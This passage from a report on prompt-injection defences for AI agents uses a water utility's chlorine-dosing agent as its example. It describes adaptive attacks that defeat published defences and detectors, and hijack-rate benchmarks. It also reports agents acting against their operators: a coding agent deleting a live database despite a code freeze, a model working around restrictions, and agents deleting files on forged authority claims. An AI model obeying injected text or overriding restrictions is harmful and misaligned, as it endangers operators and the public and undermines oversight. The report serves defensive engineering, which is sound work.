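ASIDE raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points, mostly with little loss of usefulness. It cut average attack success from 15% to 5% on one set of injections and from 45% to 36% on another. ASIDE is closer to a parameterised query than a warning in the prompt is, but the model still has to learn to act on the distinction between instructions and data, whereas a database cannot run a parameter's value as a command. The tests used fairly small models, and the method requires the software to mark in advance which text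 is data.

### Defences inside the prompt and the model

Most defences leave the model's basic design alone and try to make it more likely to follow the right text. The simplest is a firm rule in the system prompt. Delimiters show where outside text begins and ends. Spotlighting uses marks to distinguish trusted text from outside text and tells the model which to follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model does not overlook it. All of these defences are more text in the same sequence as the injection, and a persuasive injection can outweigh them.

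Other defences retrain the model. StruQ trains it to follow instructions only if they appear in a specially marked block. SecAlign trains it on pairs of responses to text containing an injection, so that it prefers the response that carries out the user's task over the one that obeys the injection.

Training on an instruction hierarchy teaches the model to rank its sources. The ranking that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used at OpenAI starts with the system message, followed by the application developer, the user and finally the results of tool calls. They define the intended behaviour as a procedure. It starts with the set of all possible responses, *B₀*, and takes the sources in order of rank. If *Cᵢ* is the set of responses that satisfy source *i*, then:

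- *Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ* if at least one response satisfies both the new source and the higher-ranked ones;
- *Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁* otherwise, which means the model ignores the new source's conflicting instructions.

This procedure resolves conflicts, but an instruction in a tool result can still take effect if no higher-ranked instruction contradicts it. At the utility, the supervisor asked about deliveries and did not say that the chlorine target had to stay at 1.0 mg/L. A model could therefore follow the supplier's false notice without violating the hierarchy. An explicit prohibition would create a conflict, but the utility would have to anticipate every harmful action.

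Detectors are separate models that read text before it reaches the agent, or check what the agent produces, and block anything that looks like an attack. Most are small classifiers trained on ordinary prompts and known attacks. Two other systems rely on something that the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a second model the outside text with instructions to ignore it and repeat a secret key, and treats the text as hostile if the model does not repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time, with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If a tool call from the first run appears again, the outside text probably caused it, because the second run did not include the user's request.

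A detector sits outside the agent's model, but it does not count as external enforcement because it reads the attacker's text and can misjudge it. An attacker may therefore be able to deceive the detector too.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 such published defences against attackers who were trying to get around them. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated method that was not designed for their defence. A real attacker can study a defence before choosing an attack.

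The researchers therefore used plenty of computing power and adaptive attacks, which they revised in response to earlier results. For each defence, they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, and checked successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring system.

Ten of the 12 defences were aimed at prompt injection:

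| Defence | Type | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% success |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign | Training | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% success |
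| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Bypassed in every case, with above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Second run | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The other two defences were aimed at jailbreaks, and attacks on them succeeded at least 96% of the time. By contrast, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

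The percentages come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. They also do not show how often an ordinary attack would succeed. The researchers' automated attacks used information about how suspicious a detector rated each message, which an outsider e-mailing a water utility would not normally have. However, the outsider can practise on a private copy if the defence is a public product. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Other teams have had similar results with attacks designed for these defences. Narisetty and colleagues cite one attack that succeeded close to 100% of the time against StruQ on one test, and 46% and 88% of the time against SecAlign on two tests.

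Training can do better if the attacks adapt during training. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. A second model repeatedly tested messages on the current version and revised them to make it break a higher-ranked rule, such as one to keep a PIN secret. An ordinary program graded the responses, so grading didn't rely on another model's judgement.

After this training, the model's resistance to people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so its failure rate fell by about two thirds, to 11.8%. Its win rate against an older model in ordinary conversation fell slightly, from 71% to 66%. The gain in resistance is a good reason to prefer a well-trained model for the job, but an 11.8% failure rate is far too high if one failure can leave a town's water under-treated.

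### Rules that fail without an attacker

A written rule can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. Zverev and colleagues describe a simulated e-mail assistant running Phi-3. Its system prompt prohibited acting on requests in e-mails, and the user asked only for a summary. When one e-mail, from a coworker planning a team event, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, the assistant tried to send the confirmation. It treated an ordinary request to a human reader as an instruction to itself.

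A more serious failure occurred in July 2025, when the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database. He was later able to restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. An agent working on new code cannot delete live data it has no way to reach, even if it ignores a freeze.

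Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and that in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### How much written rules help

There is also good evidence that written rules often work. In February 2026, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to e-mail an agent and trick it into revealing a secret file. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and had 15 lines of security instructions, which told it never to reveal the file, and never to run commands or send data elsewhere because of an e-mail. Willison (2026) reported in June that about 6,000 attempts had failed. He took this as a sign that model developers' training of their models has made injection much harder, which matched his own experience. He still advised against using an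 agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, describes several limits of the test after the first 4,000 e-mails. Most attacks were single attempts, but a patient attacker could have built up a conversation. After a few hundred attacks, the agent started skipping e-mails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th e-mail, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An attack on a working mailbox would arrive among ordinary messages, without that warning.

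The agent's rules were also easier to follow because it never needed to share the secret and could refuse every request for it, but the utility's agent has to act on some supplier requests and refuse others. Even if the 6,000 attempts had been independent and typical of future attacks, the result would rule out only a success rate above about one in 2,000, with 95% confidence.

Leong tested written rules on a more dangerous action, deleting files. The agent's memory held a false record containing a claim of authority and a request for a deletion. The system prompt gave the agent read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion. Across 7,500 trials on 15 models, the agent attempted the deletion in only 1.76% of cases, and 12 models never attempted it. Most of the failures came from GPT-4.1-mini, which attempted it in 24% of its trials. These figures come from the corrected version of October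 2026, and Leong advises against citing the first version for its headline results.

The prohibition alone does not explain the low rate, because Leong had also changed the attacks since earlier trials with a permissive prompt. The test format may also have contributed, since it kept some models from carrying out even authorised deletions. A separate experiment compared the two prompts using the same attack. The model o4-mini attempted the deletion in 96% of trials with the permissive prompt and still did so in 40.5% with the restrictive one, despite the prohibition. With a new set of attacks, the same model attempted no deletions under either prompt.

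Another of Leong's experiments shows how text in an agent's memory can override a rule that exists only as text in the prompt. The system prompt again gave read-only access, and the user asked for a deletion. When a record in memory gave a practical reason for the deletion, none of the three models tested attempted it. When the record instead claimed that the agent's permissions had been temporarily raised, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the deletion in all 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in three and GPT-5.5 in none. The newer models did much better, but enforcement still depended on how each model handled a claim that nothing in the record could prove.

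Small changes in the defender's wording can also affect what the model does. Leong used a permissive prompt and told GPT-4.1-mini to examine a suspicious record before acting. With one version of the instruction, the model attempted the deletion in 6 of 150 trials. With a longer version, which ended by telling it to proceed with the user's request, it did so in all 150. Someone reviewing the prompt might consider both versions sensible precautions.

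The provider can also change what runs behind a model's name. In one experiment, Leong found that GPT-4.1 attempted a deletion in 1 of 126 trials on one version of the provider's system and in 16 of 74 on another. A rule that an operator has tested carefully may therefore work less well later, even if the operator has changed nothing.

### Lowering a frequency and setting a limit

Good prompts, better training and detectors are worthwhile because they make hijacks less frequent, leaving fewer to contain. A limit, by contrast, rules out an outcome whatever the model produces, provided that the equipment or software enforcing it works. Narisetty and colleagues write that a defence whose failures accumulate with repeated attempts reduces incidents but does not bound them.

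Suppose the utility's new sentence cuts an attack's success rate from one in five to one in 500 (invented figures). Each message is much less likely to succeed, but an attacker who can send 500 messages can still expect about one success. If the dosing equipment itself rejects any target below 0.5 mg/L, the attacker cannot set the target to 0.2 mg/L however many messages they send. That limit would not have stopped the change to 0.6 in the earlier example, so the utility needs a tighter one. But the engineers can work out the worst target the limit allows, which they cannot do for a sentence in the prompt.

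More intelligent models will probably notice more suspicious details, but they cannot tell from text alone who wrote it. Leong makes this point about claims of authority in an agent's memory, and it applies equally to a pasted note or a forwarded e-mail. If an attacker writes exactly what the supervisor would have written, the model cannot distinguish the two. An employee who receives an odd request by phone can verify it by calling back on a known number. The model also needs evidence from outside the message, such as a record of which account sent it.

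The software around the model often has that information. The mail server records which account a message came from, and the login system identifies the user. Software can store this in a provenance label outside the model and use the label to decide whether to allow a tool call. In the attack on the utility, the label "supplier e-mail" would have been accurate but would not have revealed that someone had taken over the account. The software could still have used it to refuse the change, because no supplier has authority over the chlorine target.

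## Measuring how often an agent can be hijacked

Checks based on provenance labels take time to build, and the utility's managers will want to know how often their agent would attempt a harmful action without those checks. Model developers publish hijack rates measured with their own tools and scenarios. Those rates help an operator choose a model, but the utility has to attack the finished agent to learn how it behaves with its own mailbox and dosing equipment.

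### Setting up the test

The test should cover the whole agent, because a model that resists attacks in one setting can fail to resist them in another. The utility's testers use the model version, system prompt, tool descriptions and permissions that the control room will use. They replace the dosing equipment with a simulator and run the mail through an isolated server, so a successful attack harms nobody.

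The scenarios come from the source-to-action table. Each combines an ordinary task, a source that an outsider can write to, and a harmful action the attacker wants. In one, the supervisor asks the agent to summarize the night's supplier e-mail, and the attacker tries to make the agent lower the chlorine target.

A test has to deliver the attack text by the route an outsider would use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. An operator whose agent reads a public mailbox therefore can't rely on a low failure rate for typed attacks.

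Testers should judge whether an attack succeeded by what the agent did, since its closing message may leave out a harmful step or report one that never happened. At the utility, a program compares the simulator's chlorine target before and after each run and searches the log for tool calls that nobody with authority requested. It counts attempted calls separately from those carried out. The attempted calls give the hijack rate, while the number carried out also depends on any limits between the model and the equipment. To catch false reports, the testers give the agent chosen readings and compare its summary with them.

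The testers also run every task without an attack. An agent that ignored all its e-mail would have a hijack rate of zero but be useless, and these runs would show that. They also reveal mistakes that the testers might otherwise blame on the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak, in 3.0% of runs, even with a written policy on when to ask for approval.

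The attackers must be able to adapt, as they were in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. They should know the system prompt and the defences, and use the result of each attempt to revise their attack. The testers set the number of attempts in advance. They also repeat unchanged attacks, since a model can respond differently to the same text.

For each combination of source and action, the results should show the share of attempts that succeeded, the number of attempts allowed and the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded at least once. A single average would hide a weak combination among several strong ones. The results apply only to the version tested, so the utility repeats the test whenever it changes the prompt or a tool, and at regular intervals in case the provider has changed the model.

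### What the public benchmarks measure

In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs published AgentDojo, a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing models. It puts an agent in simulated office, banking, travel and team-chat software. While the agent works on a user's task, it receives a tool result that contains an attacker's instructions to do something else. Programs then check the state of the simulated software. AgentDojo measures how often the agent completes its tasks with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's request succeeds. Its tasks are a useful template for an operator's own test, but its standard attacks are old and public.

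Gray Swan, a security company that runs competitions to break AI models, built its Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. Anthropic describes the benchmark in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results released with the model in July 2026. Competition participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and graphical computer use, in which the model operates a screen as a person would. The attacks were meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stolen or destroyed data, a compromised system or an unintended payment. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models, and its main result is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

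The IPI benchmark replaced Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark in Anthropic's reports. Claude models had scored at or near the maximum on ART for several releases, so it no longer showed much difference between them.

### Where the leading models stand

Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. Its system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the sections to review. An operator considering Fable 5.2 should take its figures from that card, because a newer model is not necessarily more resistant in every setting.

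Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, matters to operators who want a cheap model for routine work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that it largely matched Anthropic's best models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of attacks in graphical computer use. That weakness would affect a utility that had Haiku click through an old control program, but not one that used it to sort alarms through a structured interface.

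Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), citing Anthropic's launch page, reports that the model tied with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model tested on the Gray Swan benchmark.

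But Anthropic's summary adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. Digital Matters found no figure for the size of this regression. It points out that pasted text, unlike a fetched web page, is not marked as a tool result.

The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's Opus 5 card describes prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, which leaves out pasted text. A model can therefore improve on every injection benchmark while getting worse at resisting malicious instructions in text that staff paste in every day. At the utility, a supervisor might copy a supplier's message into the agent's input and ask what to do about it, so the utility's test needs a scenario for this. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, advises marking pasted text in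 user messages.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and has since released newer versions. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded against Astra with its safeguards on in 8.5% of 15-attempt series, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Another test, which OpenAI had revised repeatedly to provoke failures, gave the models a message board filled with instructions to act improperly. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. That result is relevant to any operation where agents read each other's messages.

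Astra's 8.5% and the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used a later set of 1,810 attacks and Anthropic used 1,130. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both reports, and its rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% on the smaller set and 27.0% on the larger one. The later test was apparently harder, though different safeguards or settings may also have contributed to the higher rate.

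### One model in four settings

The Opus 5 card gives the most detailed public figures, and they show how much the setting matters. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5 without added safeguards fell to 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of 15-attempt series. Anthropic also ran three tests of its own, with attacks refined by people or by software that learns from earlier attempts. These are the results when the model reasoned at length before acting:

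| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In coding and computer use, the safeguards were detectors for injected text in tool results. In browsing, Anthropic combined these detectors with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, and it calls the combination auto mode. An operator who builds an agent without equivalent safeguards should use the figures for the unprotected model when planning.

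Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in coding and computer use, but the successes were spread very differently across scenarios. The attacker succeeded in about a third of the coding scenarios. In computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 7.5%.

Even the ranking of models depends on the setting. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.6% of series against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5.9% against the smaller Sonnet 5. When the models browsed the web without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and only nine against Sonnet 5. A utility that chose its model from the Gray Swan result alone could choose the more vulnerable one for an agent that reads web pages.

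### How fast the rates have fallen

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was among the most resistant models available. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against it 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. Competing models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had rates as high as 92%. By July 2026, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%.

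Part of that fall may be due to the change of test. The Opus 4.5 figures appear to come from the older ART benchmark, which Anthropic lists in that model's system card, while the Opus 5 figures come from the IPI benchmark. Comparing models on the same test is safer. On the IPI benchmark, 5.5% of 15-attempt series succeeded against Opus 4.8, the version before Opus 5, and 2.0% succeeded against Opus 5. In Anthropic's coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded dropped from 7.03% to 0.56%.

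Agents also became harder to hijack when using graphical interfaces, where they had started out more vulnerable. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, as did 78.6% of 200-attempt series. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%. Those two percentages correspond to 11 and eight scenarios out of 14, so Anthropic probably used 14 scenarios, as it did in July, when the attacker succeeded in seven against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 5.

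### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can send another message. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success within *k* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

The part in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all of them fail, and subtracting that from one leaves the chance that at least one succeeds. The published results allow a check on whether attempts really are independent:

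| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts in the series | Predicted success if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, so the attempts are not independent, probably because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose attacks succeed half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate for a single attempt is 5%, and the formula predicts 40% success within ten attempts. But ten attempts would almost always succeed in the one weak scenario and nowhere else, so the measured rate would be about 10%.

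This is good news for the average deployment, but a particular utility's agent may be more vulnerable than average. Suppose that 36 of the 36,000 outside messages it receives in a year are hostile (an invented figure). If each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hijack in a year is about 7%. For an attacker who made 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 33%. But if the utility's set-up resembled the one computer-use scenario in which Opus 5 failed 7.5% of the time, 36 hostile messages would carry a 94% chance of at least one hijack.

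The last figure overstates the hijack rate for ordinary e-mail, because Anthropic's attacker had tuned its attacks to that scenario. It still shows that a particular agent's hijack rate could be many times the published average, which is the main reason for an operator to run its own test.

If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence (the rule of three). With no broken scenarios out of 129, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 2.3%. Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario, but counting all 1,290 would overstate the evidence, because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The bound also applies only to scenarios like those in the test, which involved a web browser and no dosing equipment.

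### Whether the models are now good enough

The optimistic view, stated in the title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, rests mainly on the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison, called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The case for this view is stronger than it was a year ago because attack success rates fell sharply within the same tests, and adaptive attackers got many attempts at scenarios they could study. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. The public contest in which about 6,000 e-mails failed to extract a secret from an agent running the older Opus 4.6 also supports this view.

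The main objection is that a fixed test overstates safety. Anthropic warns that testing against known attacks can give "a false sense of security". Gray Swan's participants found the IPI attacks by working against other models, so none were designed for Opus 5. Anthropic says the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable because that model was a target in the competition. The same reasoning suggests that attacks designed for Opus 5 would succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

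Anthropic's adaptive tests only partly address this objection. In the coding test, Anthropic attacked Opus 5 with software trained on earlier models, without retraining it for Opus 5. A paid contest in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly was still in preparation when the card was published.

A test result of zero successful attacks can also go out of date. In February, VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had all failed. In Anthropic's July tests, attackers succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in at least 23 of 40 coding scenarios. An operator who had relied on the February result would have been wrong, whether the newer model was weaker or the attacks had improved.

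On this evidence, a crude injection sent to thousands of addresses will now usually fail against the best models. There is much weaker evidence that they would resist an attacker who takes the time to learn how one utility's agent works and writes an injection specifically for it. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Results since then don't contradict this, because they all measure how often attacks succeed and don't rule out attacks that nobody has tried.

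### Decisions that a hijack rate can support

A measured rate is useful for comparing two models or prompts under the same test, and for noticing that an update has made an agent worse. It can also justify letting an agent act alone when a wrong action costs little and staff can undo it. Suppose a false work order costs the utility $300 for a wasted visit (an invented figure). With 36 hostile messages a year and a 0.2% success rate, the expected loss is about $22 a year. If the true rate were 50 times higher, the loss would be about $1,080, which the utility could still accept, so this decision doesn't require an accurate rate.

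For the chlorine target, the decision depends entirely on how often attacks succeed, and testing cannot measure that rate well enough. If the managers would tolerate one successful attack in a thousand years, and 36 hostile messages arrive each year, no more than about one message in 36,000 can succeed. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 108,000 independent attempts with no successes. The result would cover only the attacks tested, and the utility would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

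Averages are also less useful when failures can happen together. Anthropic notes that one piece of text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. If fifty utilities used the same model with similar tools, an attack that worked at one might work at all of them on the same day, so a regulator could not treat their 7% yearly risks as independent.

Restarting a server falls between the two, since the harm depends on what the server does. The hijack rate might be low enough to let the agent restart a reporting server on its own, but not the server that carries the alarms.

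The utility's managers therefore let the agent open work orders based on the test. For changes to the chlorine target, they design as though the hijack rate were 100% and ask what would stop a change after the model proposes it.

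## Checking every action outside the model

Once the model has proposed a chlorine target of 0.6 mg/L, only something outside the model can stop the change. The monitor does this by allowing, refusing or escalating each tool call according to a written policy. Engineers worked out the requirements for such a component decades before anyone built an AI agent, and those requirements still apply.

### The reference monitor

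The US Air Force of the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) described a threat that guards and locked doors could not stop, in which a user with legitimate access attacks the system by running programs on it. The controls on computers of the time could not withstand a deliberate attack because their designers had assumed that violations would be accidental. An agent's operator is in a similar position, because the model works inside the operation under a valid account and outsiders can influence what it does.

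The remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues restate Anderson's three requirements for it and apply them to agents:

- The monitor is always invoked, so no action can take effect without passing through it.
- It is tamperproof, so nothing it controls can change the monitor or its policy.
- It is small enough to verify, so people can examine all of it and establish that it is correct.

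Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules in a system prompt meet none of these requirements. Even a one-line rule is impossible to verify, because nobody can determine what a model will do by reading its parameters.

Small size matters because testing cannot replace verification. Anderson observed that "tiger teams" who tried to break into computer systems could reveal flaws, but that a team's failure did not show that the system was secure. The utility met the same limit when it calculated how many failed attacks it would need to demonstrate a very low hijack rate. If a program is short, an engineer can also check it by reading it line by line. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a working monitor of about 160 lines that never calls a model.

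Anderson also warned that adding security to a finished system is unlikely to succeed. Installing a monitor in front of an existing agent seems to be such an addition, but Narisetty and colleagues regard installation as largely solved, since some published monitors work with unmodified agents. Securing the systems behind the monitor is harder. If the dosing controller accepts commands from any computer on the plant's network, commands from other computers can bypass even a perfect monitor in front of the agent.

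### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that can guide the monitor's policy. Least privilege means that a program has only the powers it needs for its job. Fail-safe defaults mean that a designer should "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", as the lecture summary *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* puts it. A monitor built this way refuses any call that no rule allows. If the utility's engineers add a tool and forget to write a rule for it, the agent cannot use the tool, and someone will soon report the problem. If the monitor instead used a list of forbidden actions, the same oversight would leave the new tool unprotected, and nobody would notice.

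Common agent software applies least privilege to tools but not to individual calls. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of two widely used frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether a call with particular values is authorised. In a test with a simulated shop, LangChain executed a call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account, because the tool existed and the account number had the right format.

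Developers can add the missing check only if they know it is missing. The utility allowed the agent to change the chlorine target by giving it the chlorine tool, but it still needs a policy that specifies which changes the agent may make, at which plant, and for what reason.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the supplier's message has just led the model to propose the call that sets the target to 0.6. The monitor then does the following:

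1. It intercepts the call. The agent's software sends every proposed call to the monitor and has no direct connection to the tools.
2. It puts the arguments into standard form. The target might arrive as the number 0.6, as text, or in micrograms per litre, and the plant might appear by name or by number. The monitor converts each value to one agreed form and refuses anything it cannot convert.
3. It finds the permission granted for this task. The supervisor asked the agent to look for delivery problems, so the task carries permission to read mail and telemetry and to open work orders, but not to change dosing. The monitor can refuse the call at this point.
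4. It applies the rule for the tool. If the task did include dosing, the monitor would compare the requested value with the limits in the policy, using facts that it gathers itself. It reads the current target from the dosing controller and ignores whatever the model has written about it.
5. It allows, refuses or escalates the call. If it allows the call, it carries out the action itself. If it refuses, it returns a short reason to the model, and if it escalates, the call waits for a person.
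6. It logs the original call, the standard form, the permission, the version of the rule, the decision, the reason and the result.

Whole numbers are the safest standard form for quantities such as the chlorine target. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 1.1 minus 1.0 is slightly more than 0.1, so a monitor with a limit of 0.1 could block a step that the policy permits. The utility's monitor therefore stores targets in hundredths of a milligram per litre, so the same step is 110 minus 100, or exactly 10.

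The permission can be a token, a small signed record that the agent presents with the call. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes tokens that each name one agent, one action, one resource and one session, and that have an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. Before the action runs, the monitor checks the signature to detect any alteration and confirms that the token is unrevoked, has calls remaining and matches the call. Saltzer and Schroeder call such an unforgeable ticket a capability.

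Rules can conflict, so the policy needs to set the order in which they are checked. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks every rule forbidding a call before any rule allowing it, and blocks the call if no rule applies. Its rules refer to the tool's name and the values of its arguments, so a policy can allow messages to one recipient and no other.

An action that the monitor rejects must not run. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) found that attack success fell from 48.3% to 10.8% when a safety warning halted the agent instead of only being logged, although most of those attacks altered the agent's plan directly rather than through content it read. The monitor should also refuse an action when it has an internal error, as Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate monitor does.

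Returning a reason for a refusal lets an uncompromised agent carry on with the rest of its job, but it also gives an attacker feedback. Mellafe Zuvic tested this by passing ScopeGate's reasons to a model that played the attacker for 40 rounds. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused all of them. The test was small, but the result fits the design, because knowing that an account is missing from the approved list does not help an attacker add it.

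### Who holds the credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof that a caller may use it. If the agent's software held the key to the dosing controller, a hijacked agent could skip the monitor and contact the controller directly through any general-purpose tool, such as one that runs commands or sends web requests. A key in the model's context could also leak, as confidential files did in EchoLeak. The monitor must be invoked for every action, but that would then depend on the model sending its actions through the monitor.

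The monitor holds the key, and the agent holds only a token that works nowhere except with the monitor. In *Delegation Without Trust*, an agent's permission starts from a person's login, each handover to another agent can only narrow it, and the monitor checks it on every call. A completely hijacked agent can still misuse its own permission, but it cannot obtain a wider one. In the paper's own tests, four kinds of attack, including token theft and the takeover of a subordinate agent, succeeded with ordinary agent software but failed against this monitor.

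Subordinate agents need particular care. Li, Huang and colleagues found that in the coding agents they tested, a sub-agent inherits its parent's permissions, so an agent that only has to read a web page may be able to delete files. *AGENTCAP* sets a stricter condition. A token passed from a parent to a child must name the same action and the same resource, and if *b* is the budget of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further handovers allowed, the child's values must satisfy:

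*b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d*

*d* shrinks at every handover, so the chain must end. At the utility, an agent that summarises supplier mail for the main agent would receive permission only to read the mailbox for ten minutes.

The key and the policy also have to be out of the agent's reach. The utility runs the monitor on a separate computer under an account that the agent's software cannot use, and only named engineers can change the policy. The dosing controller accepts new targets only from the monitor and the control-room panel.

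### Sandboxes, network limits and interlocks

Other controls make up for some of the monitor's weaknesses. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit the files, programs and devices that a process can reach. Network limits restrict which computers it can contact. Together they force every action through the monitor, since an agent that can connect only to the monitor has no other way to reach the equipment.

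*AuthorityLens* (2026) shows the value of limiting which files an agent's process can touch. The coding agent OpenCode checked requests to delete files outside its workspace by examining the command's wording. An equivalent command worded differently got past the check and deleted the files. In Codex, another coding agent, restrictions on the process's file access still blocked such deletions when a request got past the wording check.

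Li, Huang and colleagues note that a sandbox confines the agent as a whole but does not separate the supervisor's request from the supplier's message inside it. If the agent needs access to dosing, the sandbox has to allow it, and only the monitor can check the commands the agent then sends.

An interlock is a device or protective logic in the equipment that prevents a dangerous state. For example, the utility's dosing controller enforces the permitted range of targets whether a command comes from the monitor, a technician or an intruder. This limit still works if the engineers have made a mistake in the monitor's policy. However, the interlock has no information about who requested a change or why, so its limits must be wide enough for every legitimate use. The monitor can apply tighter limits because it can identify a request as coming from an agent.

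### The rule for the chlorine target

The utility's engineers write the agent's rule as follows. All the figures are invented.

```
Request: set the chlorine target at one plant to NEW, citing a work order

CURRENT   = present target, read from the plant's dosing controller
STEP      = size of the difference between NEW and CURRENT
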